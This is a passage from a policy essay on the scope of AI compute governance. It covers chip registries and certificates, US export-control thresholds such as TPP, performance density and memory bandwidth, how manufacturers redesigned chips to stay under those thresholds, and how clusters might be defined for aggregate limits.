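# The scope of compute governance: which AI chips and uses a certification scheme should cover

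## What a compute certificate is and what its scope decides

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. For the largest systems, that hardware consists of AI chips, which are processors with designs suited to AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Compute governance means regulating AI through this hardware. Several proposals would have a government or an international body record who holds the chips, where they are and sometimes what they do. The records might be certificates, a registry, or both. Every such scheme has a scope, which is the set of chips, quantities, users and uses to which its duties apply. A chip inside the scope is called a covered chip. The scope can be so wide that it burdens people who pose no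 relevant risk (over-inclusion), or so narrow that it leaves dangerous hardware unrecorded (under-inclusion).

### Measuring compute

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic in a whole job, such as training one model. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip or a group of chips performs each second. Multiplying that speed by the job's running time gives the total FLOP.

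Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. (US export rules use another measure, total processing performance or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.)

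The draft treaty uses the two units together. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and separately forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at their rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need roughly two years to reach the banned total, and longer in practice because clusters rarely sustain their rated speed. The hardware limit therefore makes breaching the training limit impractically slow, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for it. It constrains smaller runs less. The draft also requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, a total the same sixteen chips could pass in a little over a week.

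### Certificates, registries, licences and chip features

A compute certificate is a document or digital record attesting that a chip, shipment, data centre or workload meets stated conditions. For example, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting exporters ship additional chips abroad if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has certified those chips as "High Security".

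A chip registry records individual chips, their owners and their locations, and someone updates it whenever a chip is sold, moved or destroyed. An export licence only gives a government's permission for one particular transfer of goods. A later transfer may need its own licence, but the licensing system does not by itself produce a running list of where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that US export controls depend on an ability to check who uses a chip after the sale and to notice diversion through third countries, which the controls themselves do not provide.

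Some proposals would build that ability into the chip. One design has the chip exchange signals with servers around the world, whose response times reveal its rough position. But anyone who extracts the secret key inside the chip can make it appear to be somewhere else, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their low-technology alternative is to send inspectors to count chips and install cameras, which could start at once but requires access to the building. Meters that count a chip's operations are further off. Ansari says they still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

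These instruments would depend on each other. A certificate might rely on a registry entry, which an inspector or a location signal might confirm. But the instruments need not cover the same chips. A registry can list a chip from 2022 by its serial number, while a location feature that has to be built into the silicon covers only chips made after the feature is introduced.

### Why regulators look to hardware

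The standard argument for governing compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares compute with the other inputs to AI, chiefly data and algorithms. Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with a heavy power supply and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same processing time, whereas a published dataset or algorithm can spread without limit. It is quantifiable because one can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply is also concentrated in a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

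The claim about concentration has held up. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still find a single dominant fabricator, a single maker of the lithography machines and only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The claim about detectability needs more qualification, because it applies to large data centres and much less to smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment outside. They also report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Much of the rest may be traceable with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million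 chips could remain unaccounted for.

The practical case for a registry is that it tracks chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart advise this over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because advances in distributed training may let many small sites act as one large one.

### One chip's path through a registry

Sastry and colleagues sketch an international chip registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion and decide who was liable for it. Each chip would carry a physical identifier from production onwards, so that factories, testing firms and cloud companies could maintain a chain of custody, a record of who has held the chip. They leave open how to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. They worry less about unregistered "ghost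 chips", because they think a secret factory anywhere near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build.

*OHGOOD* describes the procedure. It is named after the international non-profit it proposes, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. A manufacturer that finishes a data-centre GPU priced at $40,000, for example, would send the non-profit the chip's identifier and specifications. Manufacturers already issue serial numbers, but a better identifier would be hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A small secure component holding a unique cryptographic key could provide one. Such components cost less than a dollar as separate parts, but here they would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor so that nobody could swap them.

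A cloud company then buys the chip, and both sides confirm the sale within about seven days. The buyer's confirmation is essential because a seller could otherwise keep the chip and claim to have sold it. Each party has already proved its identity and named the people who ultimately own it when opening an account, which makes it harder to buy through a shell company.

Next the cloud company rents the chip to an AI developer. The cloud company still owns the chip, but the developer now controls the computing, so the registry also needs an entry for the rental. Because some rentals last only an hour, *OHGOOD* suggests that customers authorise their cloud provider to post entries to their account automatically.

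The chip may also leave the registry. Some high-end GPUs work equally well for video games or 3D rendering, and when a private buyer purchases one, the retailer would record a low-risk transfer, keep the order number and let tracking stop. If an organisation doing high-risk training later buys that GPU second-hand, it must register the GPU again. When a tracked chip reaches the end of its life, its owner reports it as destroyed, broken, lost or stolen, and a large batch of such reports might prompt an investigation. According to *OHGOOD*, these reports should be few because owners who upgrade usually sell their old chips.

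*OHGOOD* proposes a deposit to give owners a reason to keep registry entries current. It would be perhaps 5% of the chip's price, repaid in five yearly instalments to whoever owns the chip at the time. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would point investigators to the last registered holder. Because $400 is small compared with what the chip is worth to a smuggler, the deposit looks more likely to get careless owners to update their entries than to deter smugglers.

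The two proposals differ on secrecy. *OHGOOD* proposes publishing the whole registry by default, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. Sastry and colleagues want to know, before anyone builds a registry, whose privacy it would infringe, how an oppressive government might misuse it, and whether it can leave out small consumers.

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, examined a national registry and found that registering chips at manufacture seemed easier than tracking later sales abroad. Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market, so BIS would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors to register new chips. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them, so a registry that begins with a sale would miss those chips unless its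 scope named them. Later sales are harder to track because the United States has precedents for making American firms report where sensitive goods go, but none for making a Malaysian reseller report a sale to an Indian buyer. To require such disclosure, it would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. The report also judged that BIS lacked the money to run the system, and that on-chip security features were hard to implement and could probably be bypassed.

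### The questions a scope must answer

Each step in that path depends on what the scheme covers. At the factory, someone must decide which items count. *OHGOOD* would cover chips that could feasibly form a significant part of the hardware for training a high-risk model, and it notes that removing a doubtful chip from a registry later is easier than finding one that was never registered. At the point of sale, quantity matters, since one gaming GPU may be harmless but several thousand may not be. For rentals, someone must decide whether the duty falls on the machine's owner or the customer, or applies only to certain kinds of work.

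The choice of which harms justify coverage constrains the answers to these questions. The registry in the Convergence Analysis report would mainly help enforce export controls against China, so it would naturally cover the chips those controls restrict. *OHGOOD* targets dangerous training runs, so it can stop covering a chip once the chip is obsolete for that purpose. Other harms need far less hardware. Specialised military AI, an example from Sastry and colleagues, can pose major risks with little compute. A scheme would have to cover ordinary computers to regulate such AI through chips. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend that compute governance exclude small-scale and non-AI hardware and that other policies deal with such cases.

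Proposals that aim to prevent the same harm can still differ in scope. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals for preventing catastrophe from frontier AI, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. All three would require monitoring or licensing of hardware above a certain capacity. These thresholds differ widely when converted to H100s, which we do here by assuming that all three proposals count 16-bit operations.

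| Proposal | Duties begin at | In H100s | Cluster of 64 H100s | Cluster of 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | covered | covered |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 | not covered | covered |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,000 | not covered | not covered |

A university with 64 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility under the draft treaty, but would fall below the hardware threshold in the other two. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because, with a higher one, a developer could spread a banned training run over many clusters that each stay below it. They also wanted to spare private individuals, and estimated that very few own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The gap between 16 and 1,000 therefore depends on estimates of how much compute the harm requires, how hard people will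 try to cheat and who can tolerate inspection.

### What exists in December 2026

Before November 2026, the United States already required export licences for advanced GPUs going to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other states wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that a further rule took effect on 19 November. The rule adds five countries and requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies from the restricted states access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. This markedly widens the scope of the controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service its regulations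 did not cover.

National disclosure duties are piecemeal. Under the November rule, exporters who ship to American-owned buyers in the five added countries can avoid the licence if they report the transaction. An American executive order of October 2023 imposed a broader duty, requiring companies to report the location and total power of their large computing clusters, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This is a stated intention, and the only source for it here is a news report, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

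International registries and compute certificates are still proposals, as far as the 2026 literature shows. In April, Ansari described international schemes as conceptual or in early negotiation. Seven of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July include a registry of chip locations, which states would have to create. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still urged governments to identify existing stockpiles of AI chips and to require tamper-resistant location tracking in the next generation of chips.

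## Which chips count: performance, memory and market

The hardware thresholds in recent proposals range from 16 H100s to about 1,000, but a real cluster may hold gaming cards, older data-centre GPUs and chips that a cloud company designed for itself. A scheme needs a rule for which of these chips it covers. The rule could be based on a chip's calculation speed, its calculation speed per unit of area, how quickly it reads from memory or how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. It could also be based on the market the manufacturer sells to, or on a list of named models.

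US export controls have used all of these tests since 2022. Since then, Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips for China to fall just outside the rules, and BIS has repeatedly changed the rules in response. This history is unusually direct evidence of how each test fails.

### Arithmetic speed

The main American measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

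TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a factor of 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

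The usual figure for the H100, 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, already includes the factor of 2, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The Vanguard USA converts 12 million TPP into about 750 H100s, which implies a similar figure of about 16,000 per chip. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so multiplying by 8 gives almost the same TPP.

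The formula's conventions stop manufacturers from choosing inputs that understate a chip's performance. If a chip works in several formats, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, their scores are added together. The speed must be the one for dense calculations, in which the chip does not skip zeros. Nvidia advertises speeds with zero-skipping that are double the dense ones, and multiplying those by the bit length would overstate the H100's TPP at over 31,000.

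Anyone can calculate TPP from a data sheet, which is a great advantage, but it measures a theoretical peak. A chip reaches that peak only if its memory and its links to other chips supply data fast enough, and TPP leaves both out. The weighting by bit length can also mislead. A developer who learns to run a job with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers gets up to twice as much work from an H100, while the chip's TPP stays the same.

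### Performance density

If a manufacturer cut the H100 into four equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main American threshold of 4,800. A buyer could then wire the four back together with some loss of speed. BIS added a second measure, performance density, in October 2023 to catch such designs, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips* (2026).

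Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. A quarter of the chip would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4.

However, the density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If an H100 were divided into ten smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, so the test would not apply to them. Connecting ten small chips sacrifices more speed and requires more packaging than connecting four, so the floor makes sense if few buyers are likely to do it.

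A manufacturer might also try to lower the density by adding area. The cheap way to do this is to add dies made with older, flat transistors, but the formula ignores those. It does count the whole of a modern die, including circuits that the manufacturer has switched off. A company can therefore reduce a chip's density by switching off working circuits, as Nvidia later did.

### The text of category 3A090

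BIS combines the two measures in category 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods whose export can require a licence. The text of February 2025 sets these thresholds:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

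Paragraph b covers a middle band of chips that BIS treats somewhat more lightly. Data-centre chips in this band can qualify for a licence exception that BIS does not offer for those in paragraph a. The category applies to any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit. BIS's examples include GPUs, TPUs, vision processors and reprogrammable chips, so a company cannot take its product out of the category by calling it something other than a GPU.

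Paragraph 3A090.c controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers next to the processor of an AI chip. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the December 2024 rule that introduced it. The paragraph covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of bandwidth per square millimetre of package. One HBM3 stack provides around 800 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre, while the graphics memory in a gaming card provides well below 1.

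These thresholds still matter after the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the new control on data centres refers to everything in 3A090 except the memory paragraph, and the firm lists no change to the performance thresholds among the rule's main changes. The changes concern where a licence is needed and which exceptions apply. For example, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS replaced the 2025 text's worldwide licence requirement with more targeted ones and removed two licence exceptions.

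### Links between chips: the A800 and H800

The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, had no density test. It covered only chips that reached 4,800 on an early form of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The second condition made sense because a large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that keep passing intermediate results to each other, and slow links leave the processors idle.

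Nvidia's A100, then the standard data-centre chip, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 modified in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could evidently work around the slower links.

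In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the whole paragraph with the present paragraphs a and b (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The new criteria do not mention links, and the H800's TPP of about 15,800 was enough to bring the chip under the controls.

The 2022 rule's weakness came as much from joining its two conditions with "and" as from the choice of measure. If a chip must meet two conditions to be covered, its manufacturer can avoid coverage by reducing whichever one matters less to customers. The current text joins the test of 4,800 and the density test with "or", so the manufacturer has to get below both. A scheme could still use link speed as an additional reason to cover a chip, but it should not exempt a fast processor because its link is slow.

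### Memory: the H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, was just below the 2023 thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which paragraph b.1 begins. Its die is as large as the H100's, but most of the arithmetic capacity is disabled, so its density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 at which paragraph b.2 begins. Yet it reads memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350.

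That combination suits inference, the stage at which a finished model answers users. To generate each piece of text, a chip typically has to read all the model's parameters from memory. If those parameters occupy 70 gigabytes and the model is serving one user, the H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and the H20 at most about 57 times. The H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. This advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each parameter many times per reading, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic.

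A single ranking of chips by processing power can hide how similar their memory bandwidth is. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that Nvidia's H200 is six times as powerful as its H20, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' total processing performance (TPP). But the H200's memory bandwidth, at 4,800 GB/s, is only 1.2 times the H20's.

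The later control on high-bandwidth memory did not affect the H20 either, because paragraph c exempts memory packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function. The paragraph restricts memory supplied to companies that make their own AI chips, and leaves finished chips to the other paragraphs. Compute Law Blog recounts that BIS eventually stopped exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China by writing to Nvidia and AMD in April 2025, and approved licences for both in August.

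Leaving out the H20 would be a modest error if the scheme were meant to govern only training runs. If it were also meant to govern large numbers of AI systems in operation, it would need a memory test, and the H20 shows that this test must be able to cover a chip regardless of its TPP.

### Gaming cards and the market test

Dropping the link condition in October 2023 had the side effect of covering a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 4090. The card went on sale within a week of the original rule, which didn't cover it because it lacks fast links. Under the revised rule, its arithmetic speed alone, a TPP of nearly 5,300, put it over the threshold.

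The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles such cards with a market test. Paragraphs a and b do not apply to a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres, unless its TPP is 4,800 or more. Above that threshold, the exporter may be able to use one of two licence exceptions, NAC or ACA, instead of applying for a licence. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) confirms that ACA does not require the exporter to notify BIS. Nvidia produced a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700, just below the threshold.

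The following comparison uses the manufacturer's specifications and the thresholds of February 2025. The L4 is a small Nvidia card for data centres.

| Chip | Market | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | data centres | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | yes |
| H20 | data centres in China | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4,000 | no |
| L4 | data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 | yes |
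| RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,290 | 8.7 | 1,010 | yes, but may use an exception |
| RTX 4090 D | gaming in China | 4,710 | 7.7 | 1,010 | no |

Only the L4 is a covered chip, although it is slower than the RTX 4090 D in both arithmetic and memory. If Nvidia marketed the RTX 4090 D for data centres, its density of 7.7 would bring it into paragraph a.2 without any change to the silicon.

The basic objection to a market test is that a chip's label describes how the seller expects it to be used, but a buyer can put gaming cards in a server rack. Gaming cards are poor substitutes for H100s in the largest training runs because they have less memory and no fast links between chips. They are much better suited to running smaller models or to training that needs little communication between them.

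The argument for the test is that it keeps a large number of people out of the registry. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards for desktop computers each year. If the registry included every graphics card, it could gain more entries in a year than the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and most of the new holders would be private individuals. Frontier AI chips are also a tiny share of semiconductor output. The entire stock, accumulated over several years, equals about 0.002% of the roughly one trillion devices of all kinds that the industry sells annually.

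The American compromise, which exempts chips based on their market but only up to a performance ceiling, looks reasonable for a registry too, provided someone watches for bulk purchases. However, the ceiling has to rise over time, because at 4,800 TPP it was already below the best gaming card of 2022.

### Named models and transistor counts

An authority can name products instead of using a formula, as BIS did in its letters about the H20 and MI308. A list is quick to issue and requires no calculation. But it covers only existing models, and as the A800 shows, a manufacturer can easily release a slightly different chip under a new name. Nvidia told investors that the H20 letter also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This wording is harder to evade than a list of names, because a renamed chip with the same bandwidth is still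 covered.

A scheme could also define its scope by chip generation. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened discussed treating Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100 and H200, as a separate regulatory class for cloud access. The class would be easy to recognise for a few years, but the authority would then have to decide whether "frontier" meant Blackwell or whatever had replaced it.

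A company that fabricates chips for others may not know a design's TPP or how the customer will market it, and a customer trying to evade the rules has reason to lie. Under the 2025 text, fabricators and packaging firms must therefore presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres. Ways to overcome the presumption include providing a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, or showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The fabricator can estimate the transistor count without the customer's help by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre.

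Transistor counts are hard to disguise, but they are a poor guide to whether a chip is suited to AI. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion. A threshold that catches the H100 would also catch the M3 Max, so the count works only as a first filter, and approved designers can clear their ordinary products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has since left designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

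### The January 2026 line for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a second group of thresholds, well above those of 3A090, for reviewing applications to export certain covered chips from the United States to China or Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. All chips covered by 3A090 remain covered. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is one form of it.

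The rule names the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. BIS gives no calculation for either limit, but the TPP limit of 21,000 is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. The older TPP threshold of 4,800 is just below the A100's 4,992. Both TPP thresholds seem to be based on the products on sale rather than on any estimate of how much computing power a particular harm requires.

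The January test has sounder logic than the 2022 one, because a chip that exceeds either limit loses the easier review. A chip like the H20 but with much faster memory would fail it. The test also defines bandwidth carefully. It includes memory inside and outside the chip's package, and any connection to memory that does not count as a link to other devices must count as memory bandwidth. Two gaps remain. Memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices counts only towards link bandwidth, which the exporter must report but the rule does not limit. And some inference chips, such as Groq's, hold a model's parameters in memory built into the processor, which the test leaves out because it is not DRAM.

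A laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from every shipment and confirm its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch. These conditions are relevant to certificate design because they require evidence for the data sheet's claims, much as a compute certificate would.

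Another condition addresses redesigns by capping the TPP a company can export to China in a given chip model at half the TPP it has shipped to American customers in that model. A chip made only for China therefore has an export allowance of zero. BIS also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Under these conditions, a successor to the H800 would not benefit from staying under the two limits.

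It is harder to judge whether the limit is set at the right level. Tang and Tran report an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They note that the US government has not settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or only influence the conditions of that growth. A limit of 21,000 is far too high if the aim is to cap China at the level of the H20, but it may be about right if the aim is to keep China one generation behind.

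### How fixed lines age: the supercomputer controls

The United States faced the problem of ageing thresholds long before AI chips. During the 1990s and 2000s it controlled exports of powerful computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As ordinary computers got faster, controls aimed at rare machines began to cover the mass-produced processors in everyday ones, and the government had to keep raising the levels. In 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised the level at which general-purpose microprocessors lost a licence exception, from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS.

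The measure itself eventually became outdated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance, expressed in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The threshold in the new unit also had to be raised, and the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records one such increase in 2016.

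Adjusted peak performance, the supercomputer measure, counts arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits simulations of weapons or weather. AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The H20 scores low on this measure because it can perform only about one trillion 64-bit operations per second. A measure can therefore become outdated when the dangerous application changes, even if its threshold is updated.

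The experts who advised on these controls in the 1990s reasoned that a threshold makes sense only between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of machines so common, or so easy to obtain from other countries, that export controls cannot keep them from a determined buyer. The upper bound is the minimum performance that a worrying application needs. When common machines become powerful enough for the application, no threshold works, and the government needs another kind of policy.

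The current rules keep part of this reasoning, since the January 2026 text still provides for easier review where a foreign product outside the controls performs the same function. For AI chips, gaming cards of around 5,000 TPP put the lower bound roughly at the main American threshold, and Chinese production pushes it higher. The upper bound is less clear, because a dangerous training run needs a large total amount of compute rather than a fast individual chip, and better algorithms reduce that total over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognises the importance of totals to some extent, since under regulations in force in August 2026 it required licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item they wished to export.

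The lower bound also works differently for a registry than for export controls, which fail once a buyer can get the chip anyway. A registry does not try to prevent purchases, so it can keep covering a widely available chip as long as the organisations holding it are few enough and large enough to report what they have.

### Keeping the line up to date

A fixed threshold stays the same until officials amend the rule. The rule that allowed the A800 was in place for a year before officials revised it in October 2023. A fixed threshold tells companies which products need a licence, but it also lets them design chips that stay under it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

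An indexed threshold moves by a formula or a timetable. The 2025 rule for fabricators has an example. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the threshold of 30 billion transistors rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text does not give a figure for 2028.) Such a timetable spares ordinary products without a new rule each year, but it follows the market regardless of the danger. If a registry had covered chips by TPP alone, with a threshold of 4,800 in October 2022 that doubled every two years, the threshold would reach 19,200 by October 2026. The H100 and H200 would have dropped out, although they are as capable as when they were new. If a harm requires a roughly constant amount of computing power, a rising threshold exempts more of the relevant hardware every year. If algorithms improve, the threshold should arguably move down.

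The third possibility is to let a technical body set the line. Supercomputer thresholds came partly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on common export-control lists for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members settled on the new computer formula in December 2005, and the United States put it into effect the following April, which was faster than the response to the A800. American law also required the President to report a new level to Congress. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, which makes it an unpromising place to agree on AI chips today. An agency acting alone can be quicker still, but its decisions can also be less stable. The H20 letters needed no new rule, and BIS reversed their practical effect within four months.

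The best approach for a registry seems to be a published threshold based on TPP or memory bandwidth, plus a technical body that can quickly add a chip when a manufacturer designs around the threshold. Removing chips can be slower, because the owner of an outdated chip that stays on the registry only has to file an occasional report, whereas an export ban on that chip would cost its maker sales every month.

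## How many chips count: clusters, data centres and total computing power

One H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 1.2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a single H100 would need about 800 years to reach that total. If the harm in question requires a large training run, a scheme can ignore single chips and set an aggregate threshold, which is a limit on the combined computing power of many chips.

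Whether a certification scheme can safely ignore single chips also depends on who holds them. Before 2025, US controls restricted exports of even small numbers of advanced chips to China and certain other countries, because BIS had concluded that military and intelligence services there could use them. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS kept those controls and added limits for most other countries, where it worried mainly about quantities large enough to train leading models.

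Under an aggregate threshold, someone still has to notice when single chips are gathered into a group large enough to count. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It would have states make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but would not require them to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain outside clusters once states have catalogued them. A registry of individual chips, such as *OHGOOD* proposes, would cost more to run, but it could reveal that one buyer had bought eight chips on three occasions.

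### What makes a group of chips

Suppose a company owns 24 H100s in three servers of eight. Whether a 16-chip threshold applies to it depends on how the rule groups the servers.

A rule based on location counts all the chips in one building together. Inspectors can check this easily, and sharing a building is enough under the draft treaty, which gives three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. But many data centres rent space to unrelated firms, so three tenants with one server each would form a covered cluster even though none of them could use the others' chips. A company with three of these servers could also escape the rule by moving one across the street.

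Ownership is easier to establish at the point of sale, before anyone has installed the chips. A rule that adds up all the chips a company owns would count the three servers together wherever they were. It would also count together 24 chips that sit in 24 branch offices and have never exchanged data, and it would miss a company that bought each server through a different subsidiary.

A network test measures how fast data can move between the machines, which better indicates whether they could train a model together. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between servers because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people would not cross it by accident. The test's weakness is that an owner can change a network in an afternoon.

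The remaining test is whether the chips work on the same job. This test is the most closely related to the harm, but the evidence is in software records that the operator controls, and a group defined this way may exist for only a few hours. BIS nevertheless adopted a version of this test in November 2026. Its threshold for remote access can apply across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

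Rules can combine these tests, and how they combine them matters as much as which tests they use. The American executive order of October 2023 defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster had to meet all three conditions, so a company could avoid the definition by dividing its machines between two buildings. The 2022 chip rule had the same flaw, which let Nvidia sell the A800. The draft treaty joins location, network speed and shared work with "or", so to avoid its definition the company with three servers would have to separate them, slow the links between them and stop using them together.

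### From chips to training runs

To compare thresholds, one can work out how much training each would permit:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or recover from faults, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 16 H100s using 16-bit numbers would perform

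16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

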